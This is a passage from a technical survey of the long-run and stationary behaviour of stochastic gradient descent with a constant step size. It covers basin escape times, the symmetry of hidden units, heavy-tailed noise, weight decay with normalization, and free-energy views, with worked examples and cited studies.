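| 0.05 | 22 | 2 million |
| 0.025 | 45 | 86 billion |
| 0.01 | 114 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

At η = 0.05, a run of 10,000 steps is long enough to settle in a basin but will probably not leave it. The relevant distribution is then the quasi-stationary distribution of that basin. If many runs start in the right-hand basin and each is discarded when it crosses 0, the distribution of the remaining runs converges to that basin's quasi-stationary distribution. Taking one more step and again discarding the runs that cross 0 leaves this distribution unchanged.

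The average gradient under this distribution is not exactly zero, because some runs leave the basin. If a fraction p leaves at each step, the average gradient is about p/η times the distance from the basin's mean to the ridge. At η = 0.05, p is about one in a million, so the average gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the formulas for an isolated minimiser apply with negligible error. With h = 2 and third derivative t = 6, they give a mean of 1 − 0.375η, or about 0.98, and a standard deviation of 0.11.

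The time average of a run of 10,000 steps in this basin is close to 0.98. The average over runs depends on where the runs start. If 70% of them start in the right-hand basin, the average is about 0.39. The loss at that point is 0.18, and hardly any run spends time near it.

Li and Wu (2026) prove the general case in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation*. They assume that the loss has finitely many critical points, that its Hessian is invertible at each of them, and that the noise has finite variance. For small η, the stationary distribution is then close to a mixture of Gaussians, one for each minimum. Each Gaussian has the covariance Σ of its minimum, and its mean is shifted from that minimum by −½H⁻¹∇³L[Σ], as with a single minimum. The weights depend on the whole loss surface. The overall mean is therefore approximately a weighted average of the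 minima, and its distance from any one of them need not shrink with η.

The difficult part of the proof is ruling out rare, distant excursions. A standard Gaussian variable that jumps to distance R with probability 1/R² becomes closer in distribution to a standard Gaussian as R grows, but its second moment tends to 2 instead of 1. Li and Wu rule out such excursions by calculating the average rate at which the gradient reduces the loss.

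### One stationary distribution or several

The noise in the two-basin example may also be too weak to carry SGD over the ridge. On the right-hand side, the slope that pushes θ towards 1 is steepest at θ = 0.58, where it is 0.385. If the noise never exceeds 0.3 and η is small, SGD cannot move from the right of 0.58 to the left of it. Each basin then has its own stationary distribution, and every mixture of the two is also stationary. The stationary mean can therefore lie anywhere between roughly −1 and 1, depending on where the runs start. This can happen in ordinary training because minibatch noise from a finite dataset is bounded near a minimum.

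Li and Wu's theorem covers this case, and they tested it on a two-dimensional example with two regions that SGD never leaves. At η = 0.0025, the variances of the first coordinate in the two regions, divided by η, were 0.01336 and 0.01669, compared with predictions of 0.01333 and 0.01667.

Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, give conditions under which there is only one stationary distribution. The main condition on the loss is dissipativity: for some positive constants a and b,

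⟨θ, ∇L(θ)⟩ ≥ a‖θ‖² − b.

This means that far from the origin, the descent direction −∇L points back towards it, but there can be any number of minima nearby. The function θ² + 10 sin θ satisfies it with a = 1 and b = 25. The gradient must grow at most linearly with ‖θ‖, the learning rate must be small enough, and part of the noise must have a positive density everywhere, so that SGD can reach any region from any other.

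Under these conditions the distribution of the iterates converges exponentially, and the time average of a run obeys a central limit theorem around the stationary mean. But the theorem does not specify the rate of convergence, which can be extremely slow. In the two-basin example at η = 0.05, the imbalance between the basins shrinks by about one part in a million per step.

Yu and colleagues bound the distance between the stationary mean and any critical point by a constant that does not shrink with η. The two-basin example shows that no proof could give a shrinking bound under these conditions, since the mean is 0 and the minima are at ±1 for every η. Yu and colleagues obtain bounds that shrink with η by adding assumptions about the loss near its minima. If there is a unique minimiser θ\* and the loss grows quadratically around it, an iterate's expected distance from θ\* is at most of order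 √η. If the loss is convex, or if the gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the average loss exceeds the minimum by at most order η. Their simulations of the bias use only non-convex losses with a single minimum, so the results do not cover separate basins.

### Interchangeable hidden units

The symmetry argument applies to neural networks too. Consider a network with one hidden layer and output Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), where w_i and a_i are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit i and φ is a fixed function. Swapping the weights of two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and swapping them before an SGD step gives the same result as swapping them after it. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) calls this the most common symmetry in deep learning.

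If SGD on the network has a unique stationary distribution, exchanging two hidden units leaves that distribution unchanged, so all the units in the layer have the same mean weights. The network with the mean weights θ̄ therefore computes the same function as a network with one hidden unit, however wide the layer is.

For example, two units with φ(z) = max(z, 0) can represent the function |x| exactly, with w = (1, −1) and a = (1, 1). Exchanging the units gives w = (−1, 1) and the same a. The average of these two solutions has w = (0, 0), so its output is zero for every input. If φ is an odd function such as tanh, changing the sign of all of a unit's weights also leaves the output unchanged. A unique stationary distribution would then have a mean of zero for each of those weights.

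The average over runs has the same defect from the first step if the initial weights are random. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (2026) notes that if the units start with independent weights from the same distribution, permuting the units leaves their joint distribution unchanged throughout training. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) concludes that a training run is equally likely to end at any permuted copy of a solution.

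A hidden layer with 512 different units has 512! equivalent arrangements, more than 10^1,000. Even if a run could move between two arrangements in a single step, it could visit only a tiny fraction of them. A unique stationary distribution over the weights therefore cannot describe where one run goes, however low the barriers are. It may still be possible to describe the functions the networks compute, because all the arrangements compute the same one. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) makes this argument. In its experiment, four runs of an image classifier settled to the same distribution of test accuracy, although their weights differed.

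The units can also become identical during training. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) trained a network with two hidden units using label noise and found that the units' weights converged to each other. Larger learning rates sped up this collapse, but above a threshold it no longer happened. After such a collapse, every iterate has identical units, so their mean does too, and the permutation argument is not an objection to that mean.

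### Which basin the long run favours

In the symmetric example, both basins have the same weight. For other losses, the weights depend on how often SGD moves between basins. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, calculate this from the probability that SGD follows a given path.

Let each step take a time η, and suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. During a short time dt, SGD takes dt/η steps, and their average noise has variance σ²η/dt. To move with velocity v instead of following −∇L, SGD needs an average noise of −(v + ∇L). The probability of this is roughly

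exp(−‖v + ∇L‖² dt/(2σ²η)).

Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives exp(−A/η), where

A = ∫ ‖v + ∇L‖²/(2σ²) dt

is the action of the path. Gradient flow has v = −∇L, so its action is zero and SGD follows it without any help from the noise. The cheapest way uphill is gradient flow in reverse, with v = ∇L. The loss then rises at a rate of ‖∇L‖² and the action grows at a rate of 2‖∇L‖²/σ², so a climb of height ΔL has an action of 2ΔL/σ². In the two-basin example, this is the 0.5/σ² in the exponent of the crossing time.

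A critical region is a connected set of points with zero gradient, such as a minimum or a saddle point. For small η, SGD moves from one critical region to another with a probability of about exp(−A/η), where A is the smallest action of any path between them. Its long-run behaviour therefore resembles a Markov chain with one state per critical region.

In a finite Markov chain, a state's stationary probability is proportional to a sum over trees. Each tree assigns every other state one outgoing move, so that following the moves always leads to the given state. The tree's term in the sum is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If each probability has the form exp(−a/η), the product is the exponential of minus the sum of the a's divided by η, and for small η the tree with the smallest sum dominates. That smallest sum is the energy of the region the state represents. Azizian and colleagues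 prove that the stationary probability of a region is proportional to exp(−energy/η), up to an arbitrarily small error in the exponent.

For example, suppose the left minimum has loss 0, the right one has loss 0.1, and the pass between them has loss 0.25. With σ = 1, the action needed to leave the left basin is 0.5, and the action needed to leave the right one is 0.3. A basin's energy is the action needed to reach it from the other basin, so the left basin has energy 0.3 and the right one has energy 0.5. Because the energies differ by 0.2, SGD is in the left basin exp(0.2/η) times as often as in the right one, which is about 7 times at η = 0.1 and about 500 million times at η = 0.01.

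With isotropic Gaussian noise, the energy is always 2L/σ² plus a constant, because reversing a path changes its action by 2ΔL/σ². The stationary distribution therefore concentrates on the lowest minimum as η goes to zero. If no other minimum is equally low, the stationary mean approaches the lowest one, so a global mean can be informative. But at η = 0.01, a run that starts in the right-hand basin needs on the order of e^30, or 10¹³, steps to leave it, too many to reach the stationary distribution in practice.

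With different noise, SGD can favour a higher minimum. If the noise variance is 4 in the left basin and 1 in the right one, the energy barrier out of the left basin falls to 2 × 0.25/4 = 0.125, while the barrier out of the right one is still 0.3. The right basin then has the lower energy although its minimum is higher, and at η = 0.01 SGD is there about 40 million times as often as in the left one. Malick (2026) gives a similar example in *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions*. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) had already concluded, from a continuous-time model of SGD, that the algorithm minimises a function other than the loss.

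Azizian and colleagues also consider noise whose variance is proportional to the loss and the curvature, as experiments on networks had suggested. In one dimension, with variance σ²hL, a climb from loss L₁ to L₂ costs

(2/(σ²h)) ln(L₂/L₁).

Halving the curvature h doubles this barrier to escape. Halving the loss at the bottom adds only 2 ln 2/(σ²h), because the barrier depends on the logarithm of that loss. Flatness therefore matters more than depth. If the loss at the bottom is zero, the noise vanishes there, the barrier is infinite, and SGD never leaves the minimum.

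Flatness can also matter under isotropic noise, through the volume of a basin. By the temperature formula, a basin's weight is exp(−2L/(ησ²)), where L is the loss at its minimum, times its volume, which is proportional to 1/√|H|. Two equally deep minima with curvatures 1 and 4 in every direction differ in volume by a factor of 2 for one parameter and 2^100 for 100 parameters. With 100 parameters and ησ² = 0.01, the sharper minimum would need a loss about 0.35 lower to have the same weight. As η goes to 0 with the number of parameters fixed, the exponent grows, so any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs the difference in volume.

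#### Assumptions, proof and simulation

The theorems of Azizian and colleagues require the following:

- The loss tends to infinity far from the origin and has a Lipschitz gradient.
- The critical points form finitely many connected, smooth regions.
- The noise has mean zero, Gaussian-like tails, and a positive variance in every direction at every θ.
- Far from the origin, the gradient is large compared with the noise.
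- The cost of moving between any two critical regions is finite.

The variance condition fails for networks with more parameters than examples, because minibatch noise then has no variance in most directions. The finite-cost condition excludes cases like the two-basin example with weak noise.

The proof considers SGD only once every 1/η steps, an interval long enough for the path probability formula to apply. It shows that SGD spends a negligible share of its time away from the critical regions, and estimates the probability of each move between them. The tree formula then gives the energies. For every saddle point or local maximum there is a minimum with lower energy, so SGD is exponentially less likely to be at the saddle point or maximum than at that minimum. These results hold for any stationary distribution, even if there are several.

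Their simulation uses the Himmelblau function, (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)², a standard test function with four minima, four saddle points and one local maximum. They ran SGD 1,000 times for 20,000 steps at η = 0.01. The distribution of the iterates followed the prediction, with a peak at each minimum, which supports the claim that SGD concentrates near minima. But the function is zero at all four minima, so they have equal energy under isotropic Gaussian noise, and the simulation does not test how the theory ranks minima of different depths.

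These theorems do not cover networks with ReLU units, because their loss has kinks. In *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman prove that for a broad class of such losses, SGD's stationary distributions concentrate near critical points as η goes to zero. Their result does not determine which critical points SGD favours.

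### The time to reach a global minimum

In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) estimate how long SGD takes to get close to a global minimum. For small η, the expected number of steps is about exp(E/η), where E depends on the loss, the noise and the starting point. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to an arbitrarily small error in E.

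E depends on the worst trap that SGD is likely to meet, as their two-parameter example shows. The function has three minima in a row, with losses of about −7.2, 0 and −3.3. The pass between the first two has a loss of about 1.6, and the pass between the last two about 0.8. A run that starts in the middle basin needs to climb only 1.6 to reach the global minimum directly. But the lower pass leads to the basin at −3.3, and from there the run has to climb 4.9. The expected time to reach the global minimum is therefore about exp(2 × 4.9/(ησ²)), with an exponent about three times as large as for the direct route.

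They ran SGD 500 times from the middle basin at each of several learning rates η. The logarithm of the mean time rose linearly with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted it almost as well as the best straight line (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The times at each learning rate formed two clusters, which roughly correspond to the direct runs and the runs that fell into the trap.

If every local minimum is also global, E is zero and the waiting time grows more slowly than exponentially. Some overparameterised networks provably have only global minima, so the theory does not predict exponential waiting times for them.

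Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on R^d*, study a different limit, in which the learning rate is fixed and the target shrinks. If SGD starts from its stationary distribution, the time it takes to hit a very small ball is approximately exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 divided by the ball's stationary probability. Their assumptions cover SGD with Gaussian noise and a loss that decreases towards the origin when far from it.

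This result also shows why, in high dimensions, the mean differs from a typical iterate. Suppose the stationary distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of 100 independent directions. An iterate is then within a distance s of the mean with probability about 10⁻⁸⁰, so a run would need about 10⁸⁰ steps to come that close, even with no barrier. Averaging a few thousand nearly independent iterates, however, gives a point within that distance.

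### Heavy-tailed noise between minima

With Gaussian noise, SGD climbs out of a basin through many small steps that happen to point uphill. When the noise has power-law tails, SGD can escape faster, because a single large step can cross the ridge. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) works out how often SGD moves between minima under such noise, with and without clipping. Clipping limits the length of each update to a threshold b, and engineers commonly use a form of it to prevent very large updates.

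Suppose the probability that the noise exceeds t falls like t^{−α}, with α > 1. An update of a fixed size needs noise of order 1/η, which has a probability of about η^α. Without clipping, one such update is enough, so SGD leaves a basin after about η^{−α} steps. With clipping, it may need J large updates. After each one, the gradient pulls the iterate back within about 1/η steps, and the next large update arrives in that time with a probability of about η^{α−1}. The time to leave is therefore about

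η^{−(J(α−1)+1)}.

For α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, this is about 32,000 steps for J = 1 and a million for J = 2. In one dimension, J is the distance from the minimum to the edge of its basin, divided by b and rounded up. In the two-basin example that distance is 1, so SGD needs two large updates if b = 0.6 and three if b = 0.4. The height of the ridge does not affect J.

As η goes to zero, the share of time that SGD spends near the minima with the largest J tends to 1, provided that SGD can get from any basin to any other by the shortest exits. Without clipping, J is 1 for every basin, and SGD keeps visiting all of them. In a simulation with four minima, SGD with clipped heavy-tailed noise spent almost all its time near the two wider ones. With light-tailed noise, it stayed in one basin.

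Wang and Rhee argue that SGD with light-tailed noise would need "an astronomically long time" to escape a minimum, which does not fit the observation that SGD finds flat minima in ordinary training. Their theorem does not cover plain minibatch SGD on a finite dataset, because the noise at any θ is then bounded, and for small enough η no update can reach a fixed size b. They avoid this by adding heavy-tailed noise themselves and clipping the result. In their deep learning experiments, this method found flatter minima than standard SGD and generalized better.

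### Barriers in a finite training run

Under Gaussian noise, the exponential in the crossing time divides barriers fairly sharply into those that a training run can cross and those it cannot. In the two-basin example, setting the mean crossing time equal to the length of the run, K steps, and solving for the height of the barrier gives

ΔL ≈ (ησ²/2) ln(0.225Kη),

if the curvatures stay the same. A run of 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has about 117,000 steps. At η = 0.05 and σ = 1, it typically crosses barriers of up to about 0.18. Doubling its length raises this limit by only 0.017, while doubling the learning rate raises it to about 0.39. The learning rate therefore has much more influence than the length of the run on which basins SGD can reach.

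If the learning rate falls during training, the limit falls with it. At η = 0.005, the limit is about 0.012 for a run of the same length, so the iterates stay in the basin they occupied when the rate dropped. A mean taken after the drop describes only that basin, and which basin it is depends on the earlier, noisier part of the run. The energies of the long-run theory would determine the basin only if SGD had crossed between the basins many times before the drop.

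Drift along connected minima takes on the order of 1/η² steps, since there are no barriers to cross. At η = 0.025, that is 1,600 steps, ignoring constants, compared with 86 billion to cross the ridge in the two-basin example. So if SGD finds flatter minima within an ordinary training run, it more plausibly drifted along a connected surface than jumped repeatedly between separate basins, unless the barriers are low or the noise is heavy-tailed.

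## Whether neural networks reach a stationary distribution

The theory of the stationary mean assumes that SGD runs long enough for its distribution to stop changing. In a neural network, this could mean the distribution of the weights, the training loss, or the function the network computes. If the weights are stationary, so are the loss and the function, because the weights determine both. The converse does not hold. Suppose the training loss is L(u, w) = ½u² and noise of variance 1 acts on both parameters. With η = 0.1, the distributions of u and the loss become stationary within a few dozen steps, while w follows a random walk and its distribution keeps spreading. If w affects the network's output only for inputs outside the training set, the function never becomes stationary either.

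Most of the evidence against stationarity concerns the weights, while most of the evidence for it concerns the loss or the function.

### A steady loss with large gradients

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained a ResNet-101 image classifier on ImageNet for 90 epochs, starting at η = 0.1 and dividing the rate by 10 every 30 epochs. Within each period of constant η, the training loss levelled off, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. The gradient also did not vanish in runs at constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and extending the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs brought no clear progress after about epoch 50. A four-layer Transformer-XL language model behaved the same way. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, however, the gradient norm did go to zero.

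If the gradient never vanishes, SGD cannot converge to a point, but it can still reach a stationary distribution. Stationarity requires the gradient vectors to average to zero, which is possible even when individual gradients are not zero. For the one-parameter quadratic with h = σ = 1, the typical size of the gradient is 0.23 at η = 0.1 and about a tenth of that at η = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues instead found that the gradient, the noise and the curvature were all larger at smaller learning rates. A model with one minimum and fixed H and C therefore cannot describe their runs at different learning rates, even if each run is stationary.

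They explain the steady loss with an invariant measure. This is another name for a stationary distribution, and it also applies to deterministic update rules. For example, gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ converges to a point with step size η = 0.01. With η = 0.04 it jumps among a few points forever, so the loss changes at every step, but its average over time settles. They prove that for neural networks the change in the time-averaged loss tends to zero, without assuming that the loss is smooth or that the network fits the data.

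Let A_k be the average loss over the first k steps and L_{k+1} the loss at the next step. That step changes the average by (L_{k+1} − A_k)/(k+1), which tends to zero if the loss is bounded. The same argument shows that the share of time spent in each region becomes nearly invariant. But these small changes can add up, so the average need not converge. For example, if the loss alternates between 1 and 2 over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, its average keeps swinging between about 1.33 and 1.67. An exact stationary distribution also requires that the weights do not go to infinity. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that different runs reach the same distribution, and *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* points out that there are generally infinitely many invariant measures, so time averages from two starting points can differ.

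### Weights that keep moving

The weights can also travel while the loss is steady. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, trained five convolutional networks that were already trained on ImageNet for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, but the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing in proportion to k^c, where k is the number of steps. A random walk has c = 1, and physicists call growth with any other exponent anomalous diffusion.

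In a stationary distribution with finite spread, this growth must end, because the average squared distance between two iterates many steps apart is 2 tr Σ. Ten epochs are too short for the growth to end in flat directions. The default settings for the study's ResNet-18 were η = 10⁻⁴ and a momentum of 0.9, which give an effective learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, the influence of the starting point along a direction with curvature h takes about 2,300/h steps to fall to a tenth. With the default batch size of 256, ten epochs are roughly 50,000 steps, enough only for directions with h above about 0.05.

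A power law can even arise within a stationary state. For a quadratic loss without momentum, the average squared displacement in one direction after k steps is

2v(1 − (1 − ηh)^k),

where v is the stationary variance. Steep directions stop contributing to the growth early and flat ones late. Suppose the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, so that v is the same in every direction, and the number of directions with curvature above x is proportional to x^{−a}, with a between 0 and 1. The total then grows like k^a until the flattest directions catch up.

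Kunin and colleagues also derive the growth from a stationary state, using a model with momentum. Their formula sums the correlations between steps. Uncorrelated steps give c = 1, steps that keep pointing the same way give c up to 2, and steps that tend to reverse earlier ones give c below 1. A larger learning rate makes the velocity reverse sooner, and in their ResNet-18 experiments it slowed the growth of the distance.

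The model also predicts the average squared length of a step, η² tr C/(1 − β²), where β is the momentum coefficient. They estimated the noise from one run and then accurately predicted the step length at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. They take this as a strong sign that the network stays in one quadratic basin. But the formula doesn't include the basin's restoring force, and a random walk on a flat loss with the same noise would have the same step length. The match therefore shows that the noise level stays about the same, but it doesn't show that the weights are stationary.

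Longer runs give stronger evidence against stationary weights. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) trained a PreResNet-32 residual network on CIFAR-10 for 8,000 epochs. The distance between the weights at two epochs kept increasing with the time between them. Over epochs 2,000 to 8,000, it became as large as the length of the weight vector, about 39. If the weights had settled into a Gaussian around one minimum, the distance would have levelled off.

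Ordinary training is much shorter and usually changes the learning rate as it goes. A cosine schedule changes the transition rule at every step, so no distribution can be exactly stationary. When the rate falls in stages, each stage has its own stationary distribution, but SGD may not have time to reach it. On ImageNet with batches of 256, a stage of 30 epochs has about 150,000 steps. Without momentum, at η = 0.1, this reduces the influence of the starting point to a tenth or less in directions where the curvature exceeds 0.00015. At η = 0.001, the curvature has to exceed 0.015. After a drop in the rate, steep directions soon reach the spread for the new rate, while flat ones keep the spread of the earlier stages. If the loss also has separate basins, the time to move between them can grow exponentially with 1/η.

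### Free energy

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, assume that a unique stationary distribution exists and ask which function it favours. For noise of equal strength in all directions, the density is e^{−L/T} up to a constant factor, where T is the temperature. For other noise, one can still write the density as e^{−Φ/T}, with T = η/(2B), and treat this equation as the definition of a potential Φ. They show that SGD minimises the free energy

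F(ρ) = E_ρ[Φ] − T·Ent(ρ)

over probability distributions ρ. Here Ent(ρ) = −∫ρ ln ρ is the entropy, which is large for distributions that spread widely. The potential term pulls probability towards places where Φ is low, and the entropy term spreads it out.

For example, Φ = L for a one-parameter quadratic loss with curvature h and single-example gradient noise of variance 1. A Gaussian centred at the minimum with variance v then has free energy ½hv − ½T ln v plus a constant. This is smallest at v = T/h = η/(2Bh), the usual stationary variance for small η.

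The result holds because F(ρ) equals T times the KL divergence from ρ to the stationary distribution, plus a constant. This divergence never increases in any Markov chain. Every process with a stationary distribution therefore minimises a free energy of this kind, so the nontrivial part of the theory is how Φ differs from L.

Suppose L(x, y) = ½x² + (3/2)y², and the noise always pushes x and y by the same random amount, with variance 1 and B = 1. The equation HΣ + ΣH = ηC gives variances of η/2 for x and η/6 for y, and a covariance of η/4. The potential is then

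Φ(x, y) = 2x² − 6xy + 6y².

The loss L is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The potential Φ is 2 at (1, 1) but 14 at (1, −1), because the shared noise seldom drives the parameters in opposite directions. Both functions have their minimum at the origin, which is also the stationary mean. When the loss is not quadratic, the minima of Φ and L can differ, and Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that the most likely weights are generally not minima of the loss.

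They also state that Φ depends only on the network and the data, not on η or B. That holds in this example but not in general. For the one-input linear regression whose noise variance is 1 + 2θ², the density from the earlier section on power-law tails gives Φ = (¼ + η/2) ln(1 + 2θ²), which depends on η.

### Persistent currents

The same two-parameter example has a persistent current. A random kick moves x and y together, out along the diagonal. The gradient then pulls y back three times as fast as x, so the iterate returns below the diagonal on one side of the origin and above it on the other. Both trips turn clockwise. To measure the turning, average x_k y_{k+1} − y_k x_{k+1}, which is positive for anticlockwise motion. The update rule gives

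E[x_k y_{k+1} − y_k x_{k+1}] = −2ηE[xy],

which is about −η²/2. The distribution stays the same because as much probability enters each region as leaves it, but a recording of the run played backwards would turn the other way. When no statistic can distinguish a recording from its reverse, the process satisfies detailed balance, and SGD with this noise does not.

Near a quadratic minimum, uneven noise causes a current only if the eigenvectors of C also differ from those of H. If x and y had independent noise with different variances, Φ would still differ from L, but E[xy] would be zero and the circulation would stop. Chaudhari and Soatto, however, treat uneven noise as sufficient. In the convolutional network that Zhang, Yang and Tu measured, the eigenvectors of C and H were nearly the same, which suggests weak currents near its minima.

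A run need not travel in visible loops even when the stationary distribution has a probability current. On a quadratic loss, the correlation between θ_0 and θ_k shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh per step along each eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h. With a small learning rate, this correlation decays without oscillating, so the circulation appears only as an average over many small excursions.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops in the path of the weights of a small fully connected network trained for 100,000 epochs on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. After discarding the first 1,000 epochs, they found low-frequency components in the weights' movement and correlations that persisted over very long intervals. The full gradient fell only by about a factor of 3. They interpreted the low frequencies as signs of periodic motion, but slow relaxation in flat directions also produces long correlations,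 and the spectrum had no sharp peaks.

The paper also constructs an example in which the iterates circle a saddle point. It chooses the force directly and includes a component that rotates around the origin. No loss function produces such a force, because following it around a closed loop would keep lowering the loss, yet the loss must return to its starting value. The example shows that random processes with currents can circle a saddle point, but not that SGD on a loss does so.

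Kunin and colleagues dispute the limit cycles for a different reason. The weights oscillate at different frequencies along different Hessian eigenvectors, and with many unrelated frequencies the combined path never closes. For a ResNet-18, they plotted position against velocity along two eigenvectors and saw noisy clockwise rotation at different rates. Momentum causes such rotation even without a current among the weights, because a positive velocity increases the position and the loss gradient then reduces the velocity. In their linear model, the average velocity at any given weight vector is zero.

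### Symmetric subspaces that trap SGD

If two hidden units have equal weights, as in the two-unit network from the previous section, SGD keeps them equal. It therefore cannot leave the subspace where the weights are equal, and it can have a stationary distribution within that subspace. Near this subspace, the noise in the difference between the two units' weights is proportional to the distance x between them. This noise can pull the units together even if the loss pushes them apart.

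For instance, suppose each step multiplies the distance x by 1.21 or 0.81 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.01, so the distance averaged over many runs grows by 1% a step. But two steps, one of each kind, multiply x by 0.98, so in a typical run the distance shrinks by about 1% a step. After 1,000 steps, the average has grown about 20,000-fold because of a few extreme runs, while the typical distance has fallen to 0.00004 of its initial value. In reality, the extreme runs would leave the region where the noise is proportional to x. In continuous time, with growth rate μ and noise strength ζ, the distance shrinks toward zero when μ is below ζ²/2.

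Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, bound the probability that a run escapes from the subspace in a continuous-time model. Let Y be the squared distance to the subspace. If the pull toward the subspace is strong enough that Y^α does not increase on average, for some α between 0 and 1, then a run that starts at Y₀ reaches a larger value ε with probability at most (Y₀/ε)^α. For α = ½ and Y₀ = 0.01ε, the bound is 10%. If the noise is equally strong in several directions perpendicular to the subspace, it cannot trap the run by itself, so the gradient or weight decay must provide the pull.

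In their account, networks simplify through separate merges of groups of units, not through gradual shrinkage. A period in which the weights look stationary may therefore end with another merge. They found signs of such merges in small networks and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and observed that weight decay in AdamW drives them. They also give conditions under which the trapping result extends to Adam and AdamW. The theorems of Yu and colleagues on a unique stationary distribution do not apply here, because they require noise that can reach every region, and the noise vanishes perpendicular to these subspaces.

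### Normalization and weight decay

Batch normalization rescales the input to each hidden unit to have mean zero and variance one over the batch, so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change its output. If this holds for every weight vector w in the network, the loss satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for all c > 0, and the network is called scale-invariant. The gradient is then perpendicular to w, as in the networks that Li, Malladi and Arora studied. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, so scaling up the weights shrinks the gradient.

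If rescaling the weight vector w does not change the loss, SGD without weight decay has no stationary distribution over the weights. Let r be the length of w, η the learning rate, and G the average squared length of the batch gradient at weights of length 1, which we treat as constant. Each step is perpendicular to w, and the gradient's length is proportional to 1/r, so a step increases r² by η²G/r² on average. After k steps, r⁴ has grown by about 2η²Gk, so r increases without limit.

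The function depends only on the direction w/r, and a step changes that direction by the gradient at length 1 times η/r², the effective learning rate. Since r⁴ ≈ 2η²Gk, this rate is about 1/√(2Gk), which does not depend on η and falls towards zero as k grows. SGD with a constant learning rate therefore behaves like SGD with a decaying one.

Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is its strength. This lowers r² by about 2ηλr². Growth and shrinkage balance when

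r⁴ = ηG/(2λ),

and the effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ/G). Weight decay therefore does not act like the penalty in ridge regression here, because the length of w has no effect on the predictions. It sets the speed at which the direction moves. Li and colleagues call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate.

According to their equations, the influence of the initial length on r⁴ shrinks by a fraction 4ηλ per step. For λ = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, this influence falls to a tenth in about 11,500 steps, or 29 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. At η = 0.001 it takes 2,900 epochs. This slow adjustment also explains why the error often rises again some time after a drop in the learning rate. If η falls by a factor of 10, the effective rate at first falls by the same factor. The weights then shorten until the effective rate rises to 1/√10, about 32%, of its old value, and the noise increases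 again.

Weight decay can also make training unstable. When the network fits the data, its gradients are small and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until the loss jumps. Li and colleagues observed this when they trained a PreResNet-32 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there, and its loss kept swinging between zero and high values.

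### Equilibrium of the function

Li and colleagues conjecture that networks with normalization and weight decay reach equilibrium in the function they compute after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ). At that point, the distribution of the network's output on any given input, taken over many training runs, should no longer depend on how training began. They call this the fast equilibrium conjecture and have not proved it. It excludes extreme starting points, such as a network whose hidden units all output zero.

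In their most direct test, they trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules. The first used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 from the start, the second started with four times the learning rate and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with the weight decay instead. From epoch 81 all three had the same ηλ, and their average training and test errors became almost identical. At epoch 121, after the errors had levelled off, they set η to 0.01 and λ to zero, and the errors fell along the same curve in all three cases. They also compared the predicted classes for each test image across runs. The estimated difference between the schedules shrank as they included more runs, as it should if the distributions are equal.

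Five PreResNet-32 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random schedules for 500 epochs, and then with the same settings, reached similar accuracies. After a final drop in the learning rate at epoch 1,000, they also reached the same best test accuracy of about 95%. Another experiment measured the time to equilibrium by training VGG-16 networks, then dividing the learning rate η by 10 and multiplying the weight decay λ by 10. This left ηλ unchanged but cut the effective learning rate to a tenth. The time the networks took to recover was nearly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

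In the PreResNet-32 experiment described earlier, the weights were still moving apart after thousands of epochs, so the evidence for stationarity is stronger for the function than for the weights. The tests compare only average errors and the predictions for one image at a time, so two groups of networks could differ in which images they get wrong together without the tests detecting it. At small ηλ, the predicted time to equilibrium can also be longer than an ordinary training run.

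### Measuring loss and entropy at fixed learning rates

Two studies from 2025 tested whether the stationary state obeys the laws of thermodynamics. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained scale-invariant versions of small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers rescaled the weights to length 1 after each step, which fixes the effective learning rate and confines the weights to a sphere. They compared 28 learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 1, with independently sampled batches of 128. The convolutional networks trained for 1.6 million steps, about 4,100 epochs.

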